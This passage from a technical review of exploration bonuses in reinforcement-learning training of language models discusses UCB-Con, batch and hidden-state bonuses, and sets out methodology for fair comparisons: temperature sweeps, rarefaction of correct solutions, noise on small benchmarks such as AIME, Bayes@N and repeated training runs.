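| UCB-Con | 1/√n(a) − b₀ | with b₀ = 0.5, +0.5 and −0.4 for the same two answers |
| Batch | −(other rollouts with answer a) / (batch size) | −0.375 if four of eight rollouts agree, 0 for a unique answer |

UCB's gains on training questions did not consistently carry over to test questions. Song and colleagues suggest that returning to wrong answers hurts generalization, so UCB-Con penalizes answers the model has already tried often. UCB-Con also solved more training questions than GRPO, and generally more than Batch.

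On each visit to an unsolved question, Batch averaged 5.39 different answers in eight rollouts, compared with 4.86 for UCB-Con and 4.81 for GRPO. On solved questions, all three averaged about 2.28. Batch's extra variety was therefore in wrong answers, though it may still help the search.

The next table averages the test scores over two models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B, each trained on two sets of questions.

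| Method | Best checkpoint: pass@1 | Best checkpoint: pass@32 | Final checkpoint: pass@1 | Final checkpoint: pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.309 | 0.550 | 0.298 | 0.483 |
| UCB-Con | 0.325 | 0.550 | 0.320 | 0.494 |
| Batch | 0.318 | 0.549 | 0.315 | 0.510 |

At the best checkpoint, pass@32 was almost the same for all three methods. On average, then, the bonuses did not raise the highest pass@32 the runs reached, but they reduced its later decline, and Batch reduced it most. UCB-Con had the highest pass@1 at both checkpoints, so a wider search during training can improve pass@1 without improving pass@32 by as much.

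In another experiment, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 996 questions that it had failed to solve in 512 attempts. The bonuses increased the number of training questions solved by an even larger margin, but no method meaningfully improved test results. This may be because a bonus for new answers encourages a model to try plausible answers until it finds the right one, without learning how to derive it. A first correct answer to such a question is stronger evidence of learning if the reasoning is also correct.

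### A bonus from the model's hidden states

Counting final answers works only when a question has few plausible ones. Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, instead reward rollouts that look unusual in the model's hidden states, the vectors it computes as it processes text. They average these vectors over a rollout to get one vector h, and add a multiple of the following bonus to the reward:

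bonus = hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h, where Σ = λI + Σ_j h_j h_jᵀ.

The sum runs over all rollouts in the group, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small constant that keeps Σ invertible. The bonus is large when h points in a direction that few other rollouts share. Suppose λ is 1, seven rollouts have the same vector of length 1, and an eighth has a vector of length 1 at right angles to it. Each of the seven earns 1/8, while the eighth earns 1/2. (The actual method first subtracts the group's average vector.)

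In Song and colleagues' terms, this is batch exploration, because the calculation keeps no record of rollouts from earlier groups. Tuyls and colleagues also drop the bonus when every rollout in the group is wrong, because including it hurt performance. The bonus can therefore contribute to a first success on a problem only through what the model learns on other problems.

The first test of the bonus involved no training. For each question, the bonus was used to choose which rollouts to check from a large pool generated by a fixed model. For Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, this cut the number of checks needed to find a correct answer by more than half on four of five tasks, compared with choosing at random. It did not help with the weakest models or when the pool came from high-temperature sampling, probably because incoherent text also looks unusual. This is good evidence that the bonus can help find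 correct answers when the rollouts are coherent.

They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with the bonus. On AIME 2024, this model needed 80 attempts to reach the score that the GRPO model reached with 256. At large N, its pass@N matched or exceeded the base model's, while the GRPO model's fell below it. These results are evidence about problem coverage after training, although the researchers used the same 30 AIME problems for validation and the final test.

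Tuyls and colleagues also claim that the model discovers new behaviour. To test this, they sampled one response to each MATH test question and measured its likelihood under the base model. Responses from the model trained with the bonus were less likely than the base model's own, while GRPO's were more likely. The bonus therefore made outputs less typical of the base model, but the comparison included wrong answers, and unusual wording can lower likelihood as much as a new strategy can. Neither this test nor pass@N after training measures what the model discovered during training. Measuring that would require counting the training problems solved for the first time and comparing the count with those from GRPO and from the same number of base model samples.

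### What a training log should record

Most of the necessary information is already in the rollouts and rewards that training produces, so recording it needs little extra computation.

| Record | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Training step and number of attempts at each problem's first success | How quickly the search reaches new problems |
| Different final answers so far, separately for solved and unsolved problems | Whether the model is still trying new answers or repeating old mistakes |
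| Shares of all-wrong, mixed and all-correct groups | Whether a missing signal comes from failure or mastery |
| Problems solved earlier that now have only failures | Whether new successes are replacing old ones |

The last record can reveal changes that average accuracy hides. In *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on problems that include images. Validation accuracy levelled off after about 100 steps, but the number of validation problems the model had once solved and now got wrong kept rising. Accuracy stayed level because newly solved problems offset these growing losses.

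A single change between two groups of rollouts may still be due to chance. When Qin and colleagues revisited training problems on which every rollout had been correct, 21 percent of the new groups contained at least one mistake. A model with a steady success rate of 97 percent would make at least one mistake in 22 percent of groups of eight. Their controlled comparison is better evidence of forgetting, because retention fell further behind the longer they delayed a review.

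The log should also keep the text of correct rollouts, or at least a sample from each stage of training. Final answers and rewards cannot show when a model first used a new approach to a problem it could already solve. A judge or human reader can later use the text to count approaches, including those the model abandoned.

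## What a fair comparison of training methods requires

A training log records the results of one run. To attribute those results to the training method, researchers need a second run that differs only in the method, and they need to measure both runs in the same way. Small differences in setup can change which method performs better.

### State the claim and fix the measure first

A researcher who computes ten measures after training will probably find one that favours the new method. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3, an openly released family of language models, on 15 tasks with 16 outputs per prompt. On a story-writing task, a score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for a version trained to reason before answering, while the average embedding distance between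 stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A researcher could have reported either a gain or a loss in diversity by choosing between these two measures after seeing the results.

Researchers should settle their claim, largest N, kernel, embedding model, and judge's instructions before anyone sees the results. Using two measures is better than using one only if either can fail without the other. Karouzos and colleagues point out that their Vendi scores and embedding distances are computed from the same similarities, so agreement between them is not independent confirmation.

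The measure should also differ from the training reward. When Lee and colleagues used a judge's verdict as the reward, that judge and an independent one disagreed about whether the result beat GRPO. In their other experiments, they used a second judge to redo both the selection of problems and the sorting of solutions, which is a stronger check than rescoring the same problems.

### Include the starting checkpoint

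A method can score higher than GRPO just because its performance fell less during training, as Rath and colleagues found on hard problems. Detecting this requires comparing both methods with the starting checkpoint. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, retested published models against the checkpoints they came from, on the same software and hardware. The next table shows results for models that started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B. It gives average accuracy in percent and the standard deviation across evaluation runs, with ten runs for AIME and three for MATH500.

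| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 | 84.9 ± 0.3 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 ± 7.7 | 22.7 ± 5.6 | 84.1 ± 0.2 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 24.0 ± 6.4 | 86.6 ± 1.9 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 | 87.8 ± 1.0 |

Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that only DeepScaleR improved robustly among the models trained from this checkpoint. Reinforcement learning from base models produced larger gains, but some of these gains did not carry over to newer problems. Oat-Zero-7B scored 28.0 percent on AIME 2024, compared with 20.7 percent for its base model, but on AIME 2025 it scored 8.8 percent, compared with 8.7 percent.

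They also report no consistent collapse in diversity, because pass@5 and pass@10 mostly rose along with pass@1, and they say that pass@N fell only when pass@1 did. But in their own figures, II-Thought gained 2.5 points at N = 1 and lost 3.6 at N = 10 on AIME 2024, and DeepScaleR gained 6.1 and lost 1.7 on AMC23. These losses are small enough to be noise, but ten attempts are too few to settle the question anyway, since Yue and colleagues often needed tens or hundreds before the base model took the lead. A curve should extend at least to the N in the claim, and a claim about diversity also needs a measure that counts only correct answers.

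### Match what each method receives

The best baseline is the same training run without the change being tested. In *Diversity-Aware Policy Optimization for Large Language Model Reasoning*, Yao, Cheng and colleagues (2025) added a bonus for token entropy on correct rollouts and trained a baseline with otherwise identical settings. Average accuracy on four benchmarks was 64.4 percent with the bonus and 62.2 percent without it. Two public models scored 64.1 and 63.2 percent, but Yao and colleagues warn that those models used different data and computing resources. Therefore, only the comparison with their own baseline is evidence about the bonus.

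An equal number of training steps does not guarantee equal compute. DAPO draws extra rollouts until every group contains both correct and incorrect ones, and other methods call a judge at each step. A fair budget includes all generated tokens and all calls to other models. It also includes tuning, because a diversity bonus adds a setting that researchers can adjust until the result improves. Fu and colleagues gave a control the same tuning budget as their effective-entropy bonus. The control still favoured correct rollouts but did not account for how probable each one was, and its accuracy was 1.1 to 1.5 points lower in all six paired runs. This is good evidence that the probability term contributed to the gain in accuracy.

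The choice of checkpoint can also favour one method. *DyJR* (2026), which compares methods that reuse stored rollouts, warns that choosing checkpoints by their benchmark scores inflates the results. In its comparison, every run scored highest at the last step, so the choice made no difference. When the choice does matter, researchers can use a separate set of problems to choose checkpoints. They should also plot variety against accuracy over the whole run, because a method may keep more approaches only because it learns more slowly.

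Several evaluation settings need the same care:

- **Prompts.** Hochlehnert and colleagues found that models tuned to follow instructions did best with a mathematics prompt in their own chat format, while some base models may do better without one. Identical prompts can therefore understate the starting checkpoint. It is fairer to try the same few formats on every model.
- **Token limits.** A rollout that reaches the limit before it gives an answer usually counts as wrong. Training can make responses longer or shorter, so the limit should suit the longest responses, and the paper should report how many rollouts reached it.
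- **Hardware and software.** One model's AIME 2024 accuracy varied by up to 8 percent across five computing clusters. Researchers should rerun every baseline instead of copying published scores.
- **The text under comparison.** Karouzos and colleagues removed the marked reasoning from their reasoning models' outputs before measuring diversity. Their results therefore describe the final write-ups and could miss a variety of approaches in the reasoning.

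Every model should have the same number of rollouts, and that number should be larger than the largest N so that the last point on the curve does not depend on a single set of rollouts.

### Sweep the temperature for every model

Suppose model A has a pass@64 of 60 percent at temperature 0.6 and 66 percent at 1.0, while model B has 63 percent at 0.6 and 62 percent at 1.0. B scores higher at 0.6, but A scores higher at 1.0 and when each model uses its better temperature.

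Hochlehnert and colleagues tested nine models at temperatures from 0 to 1 and found that accuracy varied by up to 15 percent. They recommend tuning the temperature for each model and keeping it fixed across tasks. For a pass@N curve, researchers may need to tune it separately at small and large N, since more randomness helps when only one of many attempts has to succeed. Researchers should choose the settings on problems that aren't used in the final comparison, because the best of many noisy scores tends to be too high.

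Raising the sampling temperature usually increases variety, so there is no best temperature at which to compare models' variety. A fairer comparison is to measure accuracy and the variety of correct answers at each of several temperatures, then plot one against the other. If one model's correct answers are more varied than another's at the same accuracy, sampling settings alone probably don't explain the difference.

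Karouzos and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 for every model, although Olmo 3's developers recommend 1.0 for the base model. They also measured the base model at both temperatures, and its average embedding distance was 11 percent lower at 0.6 than at 1.0. The first stage of training for the reasoning models lowered it by 62 percent, so the shared temperature can't explain most of the overall gap.

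The check is less reassuring for individual tasks. On MBPP, a set of programming problems, the shared setting alone lowered the distance by a third. The recommended setting also has a stricter cutoff for unlikely tokens, which would partly cancel the effect of its higher temperature. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that sampling choices alone cannot fix the collapse, but the intervention they tested on the trained models was switching off the reasoning. They did not report whether a higher temperature would restore some of the variety.

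### Compare equal numbers of correct solutions

Suppose two models each attempt a problem 32 times. The first produces 24 correct solutions, of which 20 use one approach, three use a second and one uses a third. The other produces six correct solutions, two using each of three approaches. Both models use three approaches, but the first had four times as many correct solutions in which a rare approach could appear.

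Ecologists have the same difficulty when one survey catches more animals than another. Their solution, called rarefaction, is to calculate how many species a smaller random sample from the larger catch would contain on average. For a model with n correct solutions, s_j of which use approach j, the expected number of approaches in a random set of m is

Σ_j [1 − C(n − s_j, m) / C(n, m)].

For six of the first model's 24 solutions, the three approaches contribute:

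- 20 solutions: 1, because any set of six must include this approach
- 3 solutions: 1 − C(21, 6)/C(24, 6) = 1 − 54,264/134,596 = 0.60
- 1 solution: 1 − C(23, 6)/C(24, 6) = 1 − 100,947/134,596 = 0.25.

The total is 1.85, compared with 3 for the other model. Lee and colleagues' approach coverage is the same calculation with m = 16. With m = 2, the result is 1 plus the PCMD of d'Aliberti and colleagues.

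The size of the set can change the ranking. If a model divides its correct solutions evenly between two approaches, a set of two correct solutions contains 1.50 approaches on average, and a set of 64 contains 2.00. If a model uses one approach 80 percent of the time and twenty others 1 percent each, the averages are 1.36 and 10.5. A paper should therefore report results for both a small set and a large one where possible.

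Equal counts remove the effect of accuracy, but accuracy matters to anyone who pays for the attempts. The next table applies the same formula to all 32 attempts by the two original models.

| Measure | First model | Other model |
|---|---|---|
| pass@8 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Expected approaches in 8 attempts | 1.84 | 1.33 |
| Expected approaches in 6 correct solutions | 1.85 | 3.00 |

Someone with eight attempts would find more approaches with the first model, so reporting only the last row would hide the effect of the second model's low accuracy.

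Karouzos and colleagues compare the diversity of correct outputs without using the same number of outputs for each model. On GSM8K, the base model had a Vendi score of 1.7 from about 8.5 correct outputs per problem, while the fully post-trained models scored between 1.3 and 1.6 from about 15. Since a Vendi score tends to rise with sample size, the unequal counts favour the trained models. The drop in diversity would probably look larger at equal counts, so this flaw does not undermine their conclusion.

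Their main analysis uses average embedding distance, which does not rise just because a sample is larger. When they excluded incorrect outputs, they found that 83 percent of the fall in distance remained on IFEval, which tests whether models follow checkable instructions, and 57 to 64 percent remained in mathematics. In programming, 38 percent remained on MBPP and less than 10 percent on HumanEval.

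The two programming figures are doubtful. On MBPP, the paper's own distances imply a share of 62 to 65 percent for the final models. On HumanEval, one table lists an average accuracy of 18 percent for the base model and another lists a pass@16 of 14 percent, which is impossible if both describe the same outputs. The difference between IFEval and mathematics still supports the broader finding that the share varies by task.

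### Keep track of the problems that drop out

A diversity measure that uses only correct solutions leaves out the problems a model seldom solves. Karouzos and colleagues require at least two correct outputs out of 16. A problem that a model solves 5 percent of the time meets this requirement only 19 percent of the time, while one that it solves half the time almost always does. Two models' averages can therefore cover different problems.

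Using only problems on which every model qualifies removes this mismatch but leaves an easier set. Lee and colleagues required each of their smaller models to produce at least 16 correct solutions in 64 attempts. If a model solves a problem 10 percent of the time, the chance of meeting that requirement is less than one in a thousand. Adding one weak model to the comparison can therefore remove problems on which all the other models qualify.

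Researchers can reduce this effect by sampling more attempts at hard problems. At a success rate of 10 percent, 16 correct solutions take 160 attempts on average. They can also use smaller sets, such as two or four correct solutions, so that more problems qualify. The paper should report how many problems it excluded and how often each model solved them. Researchers can also compute the number of approaches per attempt over every problem, counting zero for those that a model never solved.

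It also helps to separate the problems a model stops solving from the solutions it stops finding to problems it still solves. Zhou and Li did this by recalculating solution coverage on only the puzzles that their model solved at both checkpoints.

### Separate noise in the answers from noise in the problems

A benchmark score would change if the model answered the same problems again, and it would also change if the benchmark contained other problems of the same kind. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls these prediction noise and data noise. Their variances add up:

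total variance = variance of success rates across problems + average variance of the answers to one problem.

Extra rollouts reduce only the second term. A paired comparison, which averages the differences between two models' success rates on each problem, helps with the first. Problems that are hard for one model are usually hard for the other, so these differences tend to vary less than the scores themselves. Wang estimates how large the gap between two typical models must be to reach p < 0.05 on HumanEval's 164 problems when accuracy is about 50 percent.

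| Comparison | Gap needed |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, one rollout per problem | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over many rollouts | 8 points |
| Paired, one rollout per problem | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over many rollouts | 2–4 points |

If the true gap between two methods equals the smallest gap that would be statistically significant, a study will miss it about half the time. The true gap must be about 1.4 times that size for the study to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Papers should report this larger value, the smallest detectable effect, because otherwise readers may take "no significant difference" to mean that the methods are equal.

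Researchers can get a confidence interval for the difference between two models by drawing a new set of problems from the benchmark with replacement, keeping both models' rollouts for each problem together, and recalculating the difference. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95 percent of the differences form the interval. Resampling individual rollouts instead would ignore the variation that comes from the choice of problems. It would also distort measures of variety, because drawing with replacement creates copies and so lowers the number of distinct approaches in a set.

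### Why 30 AIME problems decide little

With one rollout for each of the 30 problems and accuracy near 50 percent, an unpaired gap has to reach 25 points to be significant. Pairing results by problem and averaging over more rollouts lower this threshold, but the number of problems limits how far. Suppose the difference between two models' success rates has a standard deviation of 0.2 across problems. Even with unlimited rollouts, the standard error is 0.2/√30, or 3.7 points, so the gap must exceed 7 points. With 500 problems, the threshold would be 1.8 points. Yao and colleagues left AIME 2024 out of their tests for this reason.

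Comparisons are no more reliable at large N, where each problem is usually either solved or unsolved. A method with a ten-point lead could have solved four problems that the other method missed and missed one that the other solved. If neither model were better, a split at least that uneven would occur 37.5 percent of the time. A method that solved every problem the other did would need to solve six more, a lead of 20 points, to reach p < 0.05.

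Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models 20 times each and reported standard deviations of 5 to 15 points in single-run accuracy. Independent sampling on 30 problems cannot produce a standard deviation above 9.1 points, so the larger figures are probably ranges between runs. Their advice to average at least ten runs on small benchmarks is sound either way.

Averaging over runs also reduces the gap needed to show a real difference. Some gains are compared with the spread of single runs, although an average of ten runs is much more precise. STILL-3's lead of 6.0 points on AIME 2024 is about 2.6 standard errors, so it is probably real for those 30 problems. Its lead on AIME 2025 was only 1.7 points, so the first result is weak evidence of a general improvement.

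### A Bayesian alternative to pass@N

Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, propose replacing pass@N with Bayes@N, which estimates average accuracy and its uncertainty. Before any attempts, Bayes@N treats every possible success rate on a problem as equally likely. After c successes in N attempts, the estimate is (c + 1)/(N + 2), so three successes in eight attempts give 0.40. It then averages these estimates over problems and adds a credible interval, a range that contains the true value with a stated probability.

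In one study, researchers ranked 11 models using up to 80 attempts per problem and counted how many attempts it took for the ranking to stabilize. On the HMMT 2025 competition, the average was 44.2 attempts with Bayes@N and 69.5 with the best version of pass@k. On the BrUMO 2025 competition, the averages were 27.1 and 48.5. On AIME 2025, the ranking often had not stabilized after 80 attempts. In a simulation with 30 problems, it took 199 attempts per problem to distinguish accuracies of 0.608 and 0.621 with 95 percent confidence.

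These results are a good reason to use many attempts when ranking models by accuracy, but they are weaker evidence against pass@N as a measure of problem coverage. Bayes@N always ranks models in the same order as average accuracy, and the reference ranking was based on average accuracy over all 80 attempts. The test therefore partly penalized pass@k for measuring something other than average accuracy.

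The credible interval also covers only the given problems, so it leaves out data noise. The starting assumption strongly affects estimates when successes are rare. If researchers used it to estimate pass@256, a problem with no success in 256 attempts would still score about 0.50.

### Repeat the training

Even a perfect evaluation of one trained model leaves open how another run of the same method would turn out. If final scores have a standard deviation of σ between runs, an 80 percent chance of detecting a gain of δ takes about

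15.7 × σ² / δ²

runs per method. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, calculates that a 5-point gain needs 16 runs per method and a 2-point gain about 100. Both figures correspond to a σ of about 5 points. The guide stresses that σ must come from independent runs, not from fluctuations between checkpoints in a single run.

Comparisons on broader benchmarks can need far fewer runs. Fu and colleagues averaged accuracy over six benchmarks with 32 rollouts per problem, and the standard deviation between runs was only 0.4 to 0.6 points. Their method gained 1.9 to 2.4 points over GRPO in each of six paired runs, so three runs per model size were enough to be convincing. Its pass@32 was only 0.4 points above that of another method, AEPO, with a 95 percent interval for the difference from −0.3 to 1.1, and they do not claim that their method beat AEPO.

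Results at large N are often less certain. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) proposes Cue-GRPO, which gives more credit to rarer correct solutions, and reports three training runs of each method on AIME problems.

| Seed | pass@1: GRPO | pass@1: Cue-GRPO | pass@256: GRPO | pass@256: Cue-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8.4 | 8.3 | 43.3 | 46.7 |
| 42 | 7.6 | 8.6 | 47.8 | 52.2 |
| 123 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 44.4 | 46.7 |

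Cue-GRPO had the higher pass@256 with every seed, but GRPO's best run beat two of Cue-GRPO's three runs. The 95 percent interval for the gain is 0.8 to 6.0 points if we pair the runs by seed and −3.0 to 9.7 if we don't. Pairing is justified if runs with the same seed share something that affects both, such as the order of the problems, but three pairs are too few to confirm this. The main experiment used seed 42, which gave the largest gain in pass@256 and the only gain in pass@1.

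A few runs can also give similar results by chance. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning in simulated control tasks, compared intervals from three runs and from 20. On two tasks, the interval from three runs was narrower because the first three results happened to be close together, but the next 17 differed from them.

Repeated evaluations cannot replace repeated training. *Learning Beyond What You Sample* (2026) trained each method three times and evaluated each trained model five times. It averaged each model's five scores, then calculated the spread across the three training runs. Treating a method's 15 scores as independent would usually make the result look more certain than it is.

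### Match each claim to a test

Every row in the next table assumes equal training budgets, repeated training runs and a confidence interval that allows for the choice of problems.

| Claim | Measure | Main controls | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search finds successes that ordinary training misses | Training problems solved for the first time | Equal rollouts from GRPO and the unchanged starting checkpoint | Either one finds as many |
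| The finished model can solve more problems | pass@N up to the N in the claim | Temperature sweep; suitable prompts and token limits; a check for lucky guesses | The starting checkpoint does as well at that N |
| The model's correct solutions are more varied | Expected approaches in m correct solutions | Same problems and same m; a judge not used in training | The gain disappears at equal counts or under the independent judge |
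| A user will find more approaches with a fixed budget | Expected approaches in N attempts | Same N; unsolved problems count as zero | The baseline finds as many |
| Training preserves variety | Change in approaches from the starting checkpoint | Equal numbers of correct solutions; comparison across temperatures | Variety falls below the starting checkpoint's, even if it stays above GRPO's |
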